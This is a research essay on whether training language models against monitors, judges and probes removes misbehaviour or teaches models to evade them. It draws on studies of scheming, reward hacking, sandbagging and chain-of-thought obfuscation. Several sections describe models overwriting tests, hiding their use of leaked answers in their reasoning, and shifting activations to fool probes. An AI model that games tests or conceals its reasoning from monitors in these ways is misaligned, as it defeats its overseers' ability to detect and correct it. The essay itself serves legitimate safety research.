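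OpenAI later applied the method to scheming. With Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, it trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The researchers then measured how often the models took covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

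A reduction of that size can matter more than the quality of the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of covert actions. If covert actions occur in 13% of cases, they get past the reviewer in 1.3% of cases. If training lowers the rate to 0.4%, they get through in at most 0.4% of cases, even if the reviewer catches none. This is probably the best argument for training on safety judgments, because it holds even if training ruins the reviewer, which is the other side's main fear.

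This argument holds only if the 0.4% figure is accurate. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from models getting better at recognising tests, and that rare but serious failures remained. If the rate of covert actions outside tests were 5%, and training had weakened the reviewer so that it caught only half of them, covert actions would go uncaught in 2.5% of cases, almost twice the rate before the training.

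Deliberative alignment also trains the chain of thought directly. The judge in its second stage may not see the reasoning, but the first stage trains the model to imitate reasoning. The essay's author thinks this is probably fine, because the reasoning and the answer both follow the same rules and imitation leaves the model little freedom to develop hidden reasoning, though he calls his own arguments vague. A commenter replies that versions of o3 from before its safety training wrote more readable reasoning, with less of the strange repetition found in the finished model. The commenter grants that this doesn't show that imitating reasoning must make it harder to read, but objects that OpenAI went ahead without good evidence either way.

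### Training on some signals and withholding others

Many developers and researchers now take a position between the two extremes, training on judgments of what a model does and keeping the chain of thought, or the activations, for checking. In a comment that the essay quotes, Bronson Schoen explains that activations produce the chain of thought, which leads to the final behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can therefore look for a hidden cause in the earlier stages, but training on the activations leaves no earlier stage to check.

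OpenAI adopted a version of this split in its reinforcement learning guidelines, published in late September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend that graders penalise models for exploiting a test environment, but not see the models' step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend a separate live monitoring system that looks for misaligned actions and can pause a run.

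A small example shows why developers might penalise the exploit and leave the reasoning alone. Suppose that passing a coding test earns 3 points, that an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and that cheating always passes. A grader catches 90% of whatever it looks for and deducts 3 points each time. The average rewards are then:

| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty for reasoning about cheating | Penalty for cheating in the code |
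|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cheats and mentions it in its reasoning | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

If the grader penalises the reasoning, the model gets the highest reward by cheating without mentioning it there. Penalising the code instead makes an honest solution the best-rewarded option, and the model gains nothing by keeping quiet. The grader still misses some cheating, but a separate monitor may catch it by reading the chain of thought.

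Kaufmann and colleagues generalise this idea by splitting the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the chain of thought. The two parts conflict when reasoning that scores well makes it harder for the output to score well, as in the middle column. The researchers predict that training makes the reasoning less useful to monitors only when the parts conflict. By this account, rewarding a model for writing readable reasoning may be harmless, but it is harmful to penalise the model for reasoning about a hack that still earns reward.

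The split is hard to maintain in practice. OpenAI has disclosed that graders could see the chain of thought in some training runs for recent models. Even when graders see only the output, training on it could change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company therefore measures how well monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but he doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

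### Deciding case by case

A fixed division between signals may still be too crude, since some kinds of misbehaviour are much safer to train against than others. Developers could instead estimate, for each kind, how likely training is to remove the misbehaviour and how likely it is to hide it.

Suppose a monitor has caught a model misbehaving, and the developers are considering training the model on the monitor's verdicts. They think training has an 80% chance of removing the misbehaviour, a 10% chance of hiding it and a 10% chance of leaving it visible. If the monitor flags nothing after training, the chance that the misbehaviour is hidden is 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 11%. Suppose a second monitor, which wasn't used in training, catches 80% of hidden cases and raises no false alarms. If it flags nothing either, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the second monitor has nearly the same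 blind spots as the first and catches only 10% of hidden cases, the chance is still about 10%.

This method's main weakness is that developers don't know the first two numbers. To estimate them, they would need several monitors with unrelated errors, and a sceptic can reasonably say that probes and similar tools aren't good enough yet. Companies also have an incentive to conclude that their training succeeded, and once the chain of thought looks clean, anyone who suspects it failed has lost the most obvious way to prove it. These are good reasons to keep monitors out of training by default.

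The default of keeping the reviewer out of training is hardest to justify for failures that happen often and do little harm each time. One example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. If a model sandbags on hundreds of research tasks, the developers learn little from seeing it again, and training against the examples could make the model more useful for safety research. If some sandbagging remains hidden, the developers lose some work. But a single hidden attempt to escape their control could be disastrous, so for that kind of failure they would want to keep their best monitor out of training.

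The kind of damage training does to the monitor also matters. If the model has only evaded the monitor, bad outputs score below the old alarm threshold but still higher than good ones. The developers can then lower the threshold, though this will cause more false alarms. If training has degraded the monitor so that it no longer separates bad outputs from good, no threshold will help.

### What the two sides disagree about

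Nearly all of these arguments depend on facts about training that researchers can measure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common, partly because arguments about the subject have been mostly qualitative. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is also assessing OpenAI's training and will examine whether it gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such subversion.

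The most basic question is how often training against a reviewer removes misbehaviour rather than hiding it, and whether accurate or varied reviewers change the answer. The middle position also depends on whether training on one signal leaves the others informative. If penalising bad outputs also makes the chain of thought less informative, withholding it from graders protects it less than it seems to.

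Supporters of a held-out reviewer have to show that it keeps working as the model changes, even though nobody trains the model against it. It also has to act before harm occurs, at a tolerable cost and without blocking too much harmless work. The worse a reviewer does on these points, the more a developer gains from a model that rarely needs stopping.

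## Whether training against a reviewer weakens it

Researchers can test whether training against a reviewer weakens it by including the reviewer's verdicts in the reward on a task where they have another way to tell good outputs from bad. They then measure how often the model misbehaves and how much of the misbehaviour the reviewer still catches. Results range from near-total failure to clear success, and much of the difference comes from how the reward is set up.

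### A penalty for cheating on coding problems

Wong and colleagues tested penalties on the coding task in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests that grade its answers. A successful overwrite earns 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution. They ran each setting ten times, with the problems in a different order each time. They turned off the model's chain of thought, so a reviewer could use only the answer or the activations behind it.

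One reviewer was a judge, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which had a general description of reward hacking but no hint of this loophole. The other was a probe trained on unrelated examples to recognise deception. Each time the reviewer flagged an answer, the model being trained lost 3 points.

Without a reviewer, every run ended up hacking, meaning that hacks outnumbered correct answers or the model had nearly stopped solving problems. Most runs with either penalty also ended up hacking. The model solved about 12% of the test problems before training and 12.7% after training against the judge, far less than when the researchers closed the loophole. The judge classified 85.7% of sample answers correctly before training, but its accuracy fell by 43% in three runs where the researchers tracked it closely.

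To separate the number of errors from their pattern, the researchers also simulated reviewers by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. The model can't learn to exploit random errors because they have no pattern. More accurate simulated reviewers led to less hacking and better coding. Simulated reviewers that were 70% or 90% accurate matched or outperformed real ones of similar or higher accuracy. A reviewer's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty during training.

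Some of these failures need no evasion to explain them. If every answer compiles and every attempted hack works, the average rewards are:

hacking = 3.5 − 3 × recall

honest attempt = 0.5 + 3 × share solved − 3 × false-positive rate

Recall is the share of hacks the reviewer catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags. The table applies these formulas to the reviewers, using the error rates Wong and colleagues measured for the judge and the probe before training.

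| Reviewer | Recall | False-positive rate | Hacking | Honest, 20% solved | Honest, 35% solved | Honest, 50% solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.55 | 2.00 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| Judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.90 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 1.71 |

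The model was solving about 35% of the training problems when hacking began to rise sharply. At that rate, hacking already yielded slightly more reward than honesty under the judge and much more under the probe, even if neither reviewer got any worse. A larger penalty or higher recall would have changed that.

Wong and colleagues also compared hacking on the standard problems, of which Qwen3-4B could initially solve 20%, with hacking on an easier set, of which it could solve 49%. Without any reviewer, all runs hacked on the standard problems and 60% did on the easier ones, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some of the hacking rather than just delayed it.

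### How the reviewers lost accuracy

The model also learned to evade the reviewers. It evaded the probe in two stages. At first, it produced hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Later, once hacking was common, its activations changed so that the probe gave the same text a lower score than it would have given using the original model's activations. The average drop was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

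The model received only the penalty and had no direct access to the probe, so a developer can't prevent this shift just by keeping the probe's workings out of the training algorithm. Wong and colleagues contrast their finding with *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026), in which training against deception probes produced honesty in some cases and evasion in others.

A probe trained on examples of this particular loophole worked much better. The examples came from three earlier runs that had ended in hacking. When the researchers repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, the model never hacked and the probe's scores didn't drift. On seven new runs, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted by 0.32. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour in those seven runs would have missed this drift.

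The judge's strength also mattered. The researchers tried four judges, all of which classified between 85% and 93% of sample answers correctly before training. GLM 5.1, one of the more capable judges, was slightly less accurate in that test than the original judge, but it lost less accuracy during training, and the model trained against it solved 19.4% of the test problems. Letting the judges reason before answering made one withstand training better and another worse.

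The judge was slightly less accurate on hacks presented in certain ways, and these features became more common in the penalised runs. One appeared in 5% of hacks from runs without a reviewer and in 29% from runs with the judge in the reward. But each feature was only very weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so no single one explains the decline.

The average score and the accuracy at a fixed threshold can drop whether the model only evaded the reviewers or degraded them, so these measurements can't distinguish the two.

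### Penalising flagged answers or leaving them out

Developers can screen out a flagged answer, so that the update ignores it, instead of penalising it. For example, a group of four answers to one problem might contain an honest success that scores 3.5 points, an honest failure that scores 0.5, and two hacks that would each score 3.5, one of which the reviewer catches. With a 3-point penalty, the caught hack gets 0.5 and the group averages 2. The update then pushes the model toward the missed hack (1.5 above average) and away from the caught one (1.5 below), so it directly rewards whatever distinguishes the missed hack from the caught one. With screening, the other three answers average 2.5. The update still pushes the model toward the missed hack, which is 1 point above average, but it doesn't push the model away from the caught one.

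This fits what Wong and colleagues found with probes. Screening eliminated the drift in the probe's scores but not the hacking, because the model could still learn from hacks the probe missed from the start. With judges, screening didn't help. In an earlier round of the coding experiments, with three runs per setting, screening prevented less hacking than a penalty of the same accuracy but damaged coding ability slightly less. Screening also leaves the model fewer answers to learn from, and if the reviewer removes most answers, the few hacks that get through have more influence.

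The researchers also varied the penalty. They measured its share of the learning signal over the first 20 steps, before hacking began, as the average of

|penalty| / (|reward for compiling| + |reward for correctness|)

The model hacked less in runs where this ratio was higher (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe's scores drifted more. Halving the penalty, or setting the threshold so high that the reviewer rarely flagged anything, did not stop the hacking at all. When the penalty was doubled and made proportional to the probe's score, in 40% of runs the model ended up giving only wrong answers while lowering the scores the probe gave it.

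Lowering the probe's threshold raised the share of hacks it caught in sample coding answers from 51% to 88%, but it also raised the share of honest answers it wrongly flagged from 9.6% to 39.7%. Wong and colleagues nonetheless recommend setting reviewers to catch as much as possible during training, because a wrongly flagged answer loses some learning, while a missed hack can teach the model to hack. After release, a reviewer with that threshold would be useless because it would block almost 40% of harmless answers.

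### The same methods on two other tasks

Wong and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B medical questions in which patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient's mistake. A basic probe penalty didn't reduce agreement with patients' mistakes. With easier questions, a lower threshold and screening instead of the penalty, this agreement fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the half-point reward, and accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points. An improved judge reduced it equally well with no loss of accuracy.

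The probe in that result was a poor detector. At the threshold the researchers used, it caught 75% of bad answers in a sample but wrongly flagged 48.1% of the others. It still helped because screening only removes examples, and the model had enough left to learn from.

The third task was to write short biographies, with extra reward for detail. The model learned to add many invented facts. A basic judge penalty did nothing, but a stronger judge with a lower threshold, together with easier subjects, reduced the hacking rate by 86.2 points. The biographies were still less accurate than those of a model trained without the extra reward for detail, with 32% of their claims supported compared with 49%. Even the improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of hacks in the sample, but it caught only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hack during training.

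In their conference abstract, Wong and colleagues say that improved designs cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. Their November 2026 paper claims only that some designs return hacking to its level before training. It adds that no design removed hacking completely without affecting performance.

### Concealment on tasks outside the training

Evasion matters more if it carries over to tasks other than the one where the model learned it, and a 2026 experiment with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B suggests that it does. The researchers used four kinds of multiple-choice question that came with leaked information, such as a grader's incorrect scores. They told the model to ignore the leak but rewarded it for giving the answer that the leak suggested. The model lost reward if a reviewer found it discussing the leak in its chain of thought. In each run, the researchers left one kind of question out of training,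 then tested the model on that kind and on a new medical task.

On the training questions, the models used the leak almost every time and the reviewer flagged almost none of their reasoning. In the clearest runs, the same thing happened on questions they hadn't trained on and on the medical task. Penalising the text that followed the reasoning also made the reasoning less revealing, which matters for reviewers kept outside the reward.

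The published results show the clearest examples from four runs, so they demonstrate that concealment can carry over, but not how often. When the researchers removed the formatting that had marked the leaked information in training, concealment in Qwen3-8B carried over for two of the four kinds of question. The tasks were also easy enough that the model didn't need its chain of thought to choose the rewarded answer, so it could probably hide its reasoning with little loss of reward. Most importantly, the reward favoured the leaked answer even when it was wrong, so a model that followed its instructions earned less reward.

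The effect of training also depends on the reviewer's existing weaknesses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examined one example closely and found that a lie detector's score depended heavily on whether the answer was true, but also on features that merely tend to accompany lies. Training against such a detector can make a model more honest, but it can also teach the model to evade detection by changing those features.

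### Scaling the reward by an auditor's confidence

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to make a reviewer harder to fool before using it. They first train a model called the hacker to earn high scores from a fixed reward model by exploiting its mistakes. A small network called the auditor learns to distinguish these exploits from good answers using the reward model's activations. The hacker loses reward when the auditor detects a likely exploit, and the auditor keeps training on the hacker's new attempts. Storing exploits that fooled the auditor helps it recognize them later.

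Not every high-scoring answer from the hacker is an exploit, so Beigi and colleagues give more weight to answers that score unusually high and whose activations differ from the worse human-ranked answer in a different way than the better one's do. After this contest, they freeze the auditor and train an ordinary model with the reward

R(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

where R is the reward model's score for an answer y to prompt x, A is the auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, and γ controls how severe the reduction is. With γ = 2, an answer that the auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one it considers 20% likely keeps 4%. The formula assumes that R is positive, since shrinking a negative reward would help the model.

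The method was tested on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The table shows the results for one of them, Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting the tests instead of writing a general solution.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward model retrained on the exploits | Reward scaled by the auditor |
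|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Coding answers that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The auditor method and the retrained reward model use the same exploits, so the auditor's advantage comes from how the method uses them. The researchers measured the outcomes separately, so the auditor's own scores don't determine whether the method worked. The results are good evidence that a model can improve when trained on a reviewer's verdicts, although the model still gamed the tests almost five times as often as it did before reinforcement learning.

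The best value of γ was 2 for sycophancy and length, and 3 for coding. Higher values reduced exploitation further but also began to suppress good answers.

It is less clear whether training weakened the auditor. Among high-scoring answers that users disagreed about, the auditor wrongly flagged 6.8% of good answers and missed 8.6% of exploits. Elsewhere, Beigi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.82 for it on sycophancy. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen exploit. Those error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two results must describe different sets of answers. Comparing the auditor's accuracy on the model's early and late outputs would show whether training weakened the auditor.

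The contest also prepares the auditor mainly for exploits like those the hacker finds. Auditors trained on coding and tested on sycophancy or length, or trained on either of those and tested on coding, had AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Auditors did much better when trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse.

### Checking a judge before and during training

The second attempt, *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tests whether training is shifting the model's harmful answers toward ones the judge confidently passes, rather than trying to make the judge harder to fool. Jev is a commercial judge that returns p, the probability that an answer would help to cause harm. On harmful requests, the model's reward is 1 − p. Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, and at release, a stronger judge can review any answer for which this confidence is below a threshold. The danger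 is a harmful answer that Jev confidently passes, because it won't be sent to the stronger judge.

The validation has four stages:

1. Before training, developers fix the judge's question and choose the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of confident verdicts are correct on a small labelled set. For Jev, this was 0.93.
2. They compare the judge with human labels to see which way its errors run. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers and never confidently flagged a harmless one.
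3. During training, they use other judges, whose scores never enter the reward, to estimate how many answers to harmful requests are harmful and confidently passed. They compare the first 50 steps with steps 150–299. The reward passes if the 95% confidence interval for the change is entirely below zero and fails if it is entirely above. An interval that includes zero sends the decision to people, as does a significant rise according to the second reference judge.
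4. People label a sample of answers from the end of training.

The third stage measures both the number and the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, because the two can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might give 1,000 answers to harmful requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the judge might confidently pass 15 of those 100. After training, 20 of the 1,000 answers might be harmful, with the judge confidently passing 5 of them. The judge would then miss 25% of the harmful answers instead of 15%, so it would be worse at detecting those that remain, but the number it misses would fall from 15 to 5.

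The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps. They used Qwen3Guard as the main reference judge and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the second.

| Reward on harmful requests | Runs | Harm that the judge in the reward confidently passed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 11 | Fell in all 11, significantly in 7 |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 2 | Rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, both significant |
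| Probability from WildGuard, an open guard model | 2 | Flat by the main reference, but rose in both by the second, significantly in one |

In the main run with Jev's probability, the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful requests, but its share of the remaining harm rose in most runs. The 1,000-answer example follows the same pattern.

Turning the same judge's probability into a yes-or-no reward reversed the result. An answer with a 45% probability of harm then gets the same reward as one with 1%, so the model gains nothing by making a doubtful answer clearly safe. The yes-or-no reward also gave feedback less often, because the model learns nothing when all its answers to a prompt get the same reward. All eight answers to a harmful prompt got the same reward 92% of the time, compared with 70–75% when the reward was the probability. When the yes-or-no rewards did differ, they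 varied much more than the probabilities did.

An ordinary safety benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem. With the yes-or-no reward, HarmBench attacks succeeded against Llama about 16% of the time in one run and 17% in the other, down from 28.7% before training. The problem appeared only in the count of harmful responses that the judge confidently passed, which rose. That rise was significant only on medical and mental-health requests, and the second reference judge found no significant change on those, so the failure may be narrower than the overall figures suggest.

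It is unclear how much harm was getting through. Two people labelled 200 late answers. Of those that Qwen3Guard flagged but Jev confidently passed, they judged only 13.3% harmful. *Jev-as-a-Reward* concludes that the reference judges overstated such misses seven- to ninefold. The two people's labels matched only slightly more often than chance. The direction of change is more credible than the amounts, because a constant error largely cancels out in a before-and-after comparison. But the sample included no early answers, so it can't confirm the fall directly.

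### Why the results differ

The clearest difference between these experiments is whether the model had a good alternative to misbehaving. Jev's reward for harmful requests is high for any safe reply, and a model of this size can already refuse. Qwen3-4B couldn't reliably solve hard programming problems. The questions with leaked information were worse still, because the reward favored using the leak, and the model could improve only by hiding that it had done so. The same reviewer could therefore look effective on one task and ineffective on another.

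The size of the penalty also matters. In the coding task, a caught hack received 0.5 points, the same as an honest failure, so a model that couldn't solve the problem lost nothing by attempting a hack. The auditor's scaling left exploits with 5–7% of their reward and good answers with about 80%. This strongly favours good answers, provided the model can produce them and the auditor can recognise them. But if a reviewer has exploitable errors, a severe penalty can mainly teach the model to please the reviewer.

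The most important part of a reviewer's quality is how its errors respond when a model is trained against it. Wong and colleagues' judges seemed similar before training and then diverged, and simulated reviewers with random errors withstood training better than real ones. The auditor may have remained useful because it had already faced a model trained to fool it. But that preparation was specific, as was the probe's training on the coding loophole.

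The effect of training length is harder to assess. Hacking sometimes appeared 70 steps later on easier problems, so a short run can look safe when a longer one would not. The earlier version of the study, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reported that its best methods matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and produced no significant increase in hacking. An early round of coding experiments lasted 200 steps, and all three runs that used a probe as the penalty stayed at 0% hacking. But that probe had been trained on similar loopholes, unlike the one that later failed, so longer training may not explain the failure. Three clean runs are also weak evidence, because they are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. Ten clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 26%.

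### What small experiments leave open

All the trained models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model might evade a reviewer more skilfully, but it would also solve more problems honestly, which reduces the reward for cheating. So we can't predict from model size alone whether the results would get better or worse. Wong and colleagues add that probes may be harder to train for larger models.

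The artificial tasks offer one main way to misbehave, which researchers know how to recognise. A model trained on thousands of realistic tasks could find many faults at once, including some that no one has thought to label. Because the artificial tasks are built so that a model will cheat, developers also can't use them to measure how often it would cheat in ordinary training. And a reviewer trained on frequent coding hacks gets far more examples than one meant to catch rare attempts at sabotage.

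A decisive experiment would train a large model on realistic tasks with planted faults that the researchers can check independently. It would run at least four arrangements many times from the same starting model: no reviewer, a penalty, screening, and a reviewer that has no effect on training. The last is essential because a reviewer can lose accuracy as the model's outputs change, even if nobody trains against it. Only a greater loss of accuracy in the penalty runs than in these runs would be evidence that training against the reviewer had weakened it.

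The researchers would repeat the comparison with easy and hard tasks, several penalty sizes, and reviewers that make the same number of errors in different patterns. At regular points, they would measure the true rate of misbehaviour, the reviewer's recall at its original threshold, and its ability to rank bad outputs above good ones. If misbehaviour fell and the reviewer still ranked outputs well, training on the reviewer would have worked. If the reviewer stopped flagging outputs while misbehaviour continued, the researchers would use its ranking ability to tell whether the model had evaded the reviewer or degraded it.

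## Whether a reviewer left out of the reward stays reliable

The simplest argument for leaving a reviewer out of the reward is that training then puts no direct pressure on the model to fool that reviewer. No update makes an output more likely because the reviewer passed it. But training against a different reviewer can teach the model habits that mislead the held-out one too. After training, a system that generates many outputs and keeps the one the reviewer rates highest may select an output the reviewer has misjudged. Developers can cause the same problem more slowly if they use the reviewer's verdicts to choose between versions of the model.

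### Training against one reviewer and testing the others

Spillover is a change in how well one reviewer works, caused by training against a different one. Aether Research, an AI safety group, measured it in July 2026 by training Qwen3-8B on programming problems. A single visible test decided the score, so the model could either solve the problem or hack it by writing code that satisfied only that test. The reward was, in essence:

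reward = task score − λ × suspicion

The task score is 1 if the code passes the test and 0 if it fails. Suspicion is one reviewer's score for the answer, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Many runs used λ = 1, while others used 0.5 or raised λ gradually from 0 to 1. In runs where the model stayed honest, it passed at most about 60% of the tests. A reliable hack therefore earned more reward than honest answers whenever λ times the gap in suspicion between them was below 0.4. To remove that advantage, a reviewer had to rate hacks at least 0.4 higher than honest answers with λ = 1, and at least 0.8 higher with λ = 0.5.

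Aether used six reviewers. Four were language model judges. A strong model (Deepseek-chat) and a weak one (Anthropic's Haiku 3) each judged in two ways, from the output alone and from the output and the chain of thought. The other two were probes, one for deception in general and one trained on honest solutions and hacks that people had written for these same problems. In each run, at most one reviewer affected the reward, and the researchers measured how all six changed.

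Unusually, they ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. A probe could then get worse only because the trained model was writing differently. This setup excludes another effect, found by Wong and colleagues, in which training changes a model's activations for the same text. A developer who runs a probe on the trained model itself could face both problems.

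### Evaded and degraded reviewers

Aether tracked evasion with the average suspicion score on hacks. For degradation, the loss of a reviewer's ability to tell hacks from honest answers, it used d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = (average score on hacks − average score on honest answers) / σ

σ is the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If the two groups have different standard deviations, σ is usually the square root of the average of their variances. A d′ of 0 means the scores carry no information about which answers are hacks.

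If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, d′ converts directly into AUROC, another name for the AUC used earlier, which here is the chance that a hack scores higher than an honest answer:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, and a d′ of 1 gives 0.76.

The table shows why the distinction matters. Its scores are made up, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reviewer raises an alarm when a score is above 0.6.

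| Reviewer | Average on hacks | Average on honest answers | d′ | Hacks caught / honest answers flagged at 0.6 | The same after resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 | 98% / 2% | No reset needed |
| Evaded | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 16% / 0% | 98% / 2%, at 0.3 |
| Degraded | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 98% / 84% | 69% / 31%, at 0.75 |
| Evaded and degraded | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% / 0% | 69% / 31%, at 0.15 |

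The evaded reviewer works as well as before once the developers lower its threshold. To choose the new threshold, they need examples of the trained model's hacks, which the reviewer no longer flags. They have to find those hacks another way, such as by having people label a random sample of outputs. The degraded reviewer is less useful at any threshold, but its failure is noticeable because it flags most honest answers.

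One of Aether's runs shows both kinds of failure. The reward included the weak judge that read the chain of thought, while the strong judge that also read it was held out. The strong judge's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810, so the chance that it scored an honest answer higher than a hack rose from 0.4% to 19%. It still gave hacks high scores, but it now gave high scores to honest answers too, probably because the model had begun to write about its correct code in the same way as its hacks. The weak judges gave hacks scores near 0 and couldn't separate them from honest answers at all. The probes couldn't either, because they now gave high scores to everything.

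### What spilled over

In runs where hacking became reasonably common, the results depended heavily on which reviewer was in the reward. The strong judge was very hard to evade. When the model learned to evade one form of the weak judge, it largely evaded the other too, so showing the same judge different text did little to make it an independent check. Training against the judges made hacks register as slightly less suspicious on the probes. Training against the probes seemed to affect the judges this way less often, but the measurements were too uncertain to say much.

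Most reviewers got slightly worse at separating hacks from honest answers even in control runs with no penalty, as expected when the model's outputs change. After Aether subtracted that decline, training against the weak judge still seemed to degrade the probes. Training against a probe degraded all the judges considerably, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against the strong judge seemed to improve most other reviewers.

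That last result probably shouldn't carry much weight, though it is encouraging for people who want to train on a good reviewer. The model rarely learned to hack against the strong judge, and only when the penalty was very low, so the result describes unusual runs. Aether also found that on the few occasions when hacks became a little less suspicious to the strong judge, the weak judges' scores fell by at least as much. A model that learned to fool the strong judge thoroughly might therefore fool the weaker ones too. But in these cases the strong judge's score often dropped only from 1.0 to 0.9, so predicting a complete failure from them is a big extrapolation.

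The reviewers' scores on hacks tended to fall together more than their ability to separate hacks from honest answers did. If that holds up, a held-out reviewer is more likely to miss hacks because they score below its threshold than because it has become worse at telling them from honest answers. Resetting the threshold after training could then recover much of the reviewer's usefulness. The researchers weren't sure how seriously to take this.

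Aether's researchers also trained only one model, a few dozen times, on one kind of task. They therefore have little data on each pairing of reviewers, and they advise against trusting any individual estimate. They couldn't explain why a reviewer in the reward sometimes degraded less than reviewers outside it. Still, the experiments show that keeping a reviewer out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it keeps working. Aether recommends that developers who rely on a held-out reviewer have some evidence or theoretical reason to think their particular training won't degrade it. Such reasons are hard to find, since the researchers couldn't have predicted before the experiments whether training against judges would help or harm probes.

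The reviewers that got worse did so gradually, so a developer who tests a held-out reviewer several times during training is more likely to catch the decline. The researcher Joshua Clymer thinks it plausible that a few updates can do only limited damage to a detection tool, and that making one totally inaccurate might take many hundreds. But if developers keep adjusting the run in response to these checks until the reviewer passes it, they have started optimising against the reviewer themselves.

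### Penalising outputs changes the reasoning too

OpenAI's guidelines recommend a compromise in which graders see outputs but not the chain of thought. This depends on the reasoning staying informative when only outputs affect the reward. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, July 2025) reported initial evidence against that assumption from a single task. The same team later extended the work to three tasks, with ten runs for each setting.

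In the original task, Qwen3-8B had to submit the answer to a puzzle through a program. The correct answer was random, so the model could get it reliably only by reading it from the program that checked the submission. The model lost reward if its output mentioned the checking program, but nothing penalised its chain of thought. It kept submitting correct answers, so it must have kept reading them from the checking program, but its reasoning mentioned this less often. This happened whether a simple word match or a language-model judge set the penalty.

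Suppose the model writes reasoning c and then an output y in reply to a prompt x. With T for the task reward and P for the penalty on the output, the update becomes:

(T − P) · ∇ log πθ(c | x) + (T − P) · ∇ log πθ(y | x, c)

The first term changes the reasoning and the second changes the output. P depends only on the output, but it appears in both terms. If innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking outputs, the first term makes that reasoning more common. The shared parameters θ also create a less direct effect, since teaching the model to write innocent-looking outputs may make all its writing look more innocent.

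The researchers tried a remedy for each effect. Reward targeting removes P from the first term, so the reasoning gets credit only for the task. The second remedy, proposed by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so they share no parameters. In the puzzle task, the two remedies together eliminated the spillover and kept the reward high.

In another task, Qwen3-4B answered questions that came with a hint containing the rewarded answer. Penalizing the model for mentioning the hint in its output made it mention the hint much less in its reasoning, although it still used the hint. Each of the two remedies alone kept the reasoning informative but reduced the reward somewhat, and with both the model earned almost no reward.

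The remaining task is weaker evidence. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and lost reward for writing the derivative out in full. The expanded derivative also disappeared from its reasoning. A reader objected that the model hadn't hidden anything, since writing the derivative out was what the penalty was meant to stop. The researchers agreed that this task showed a large change in the reasoning, not concealment.

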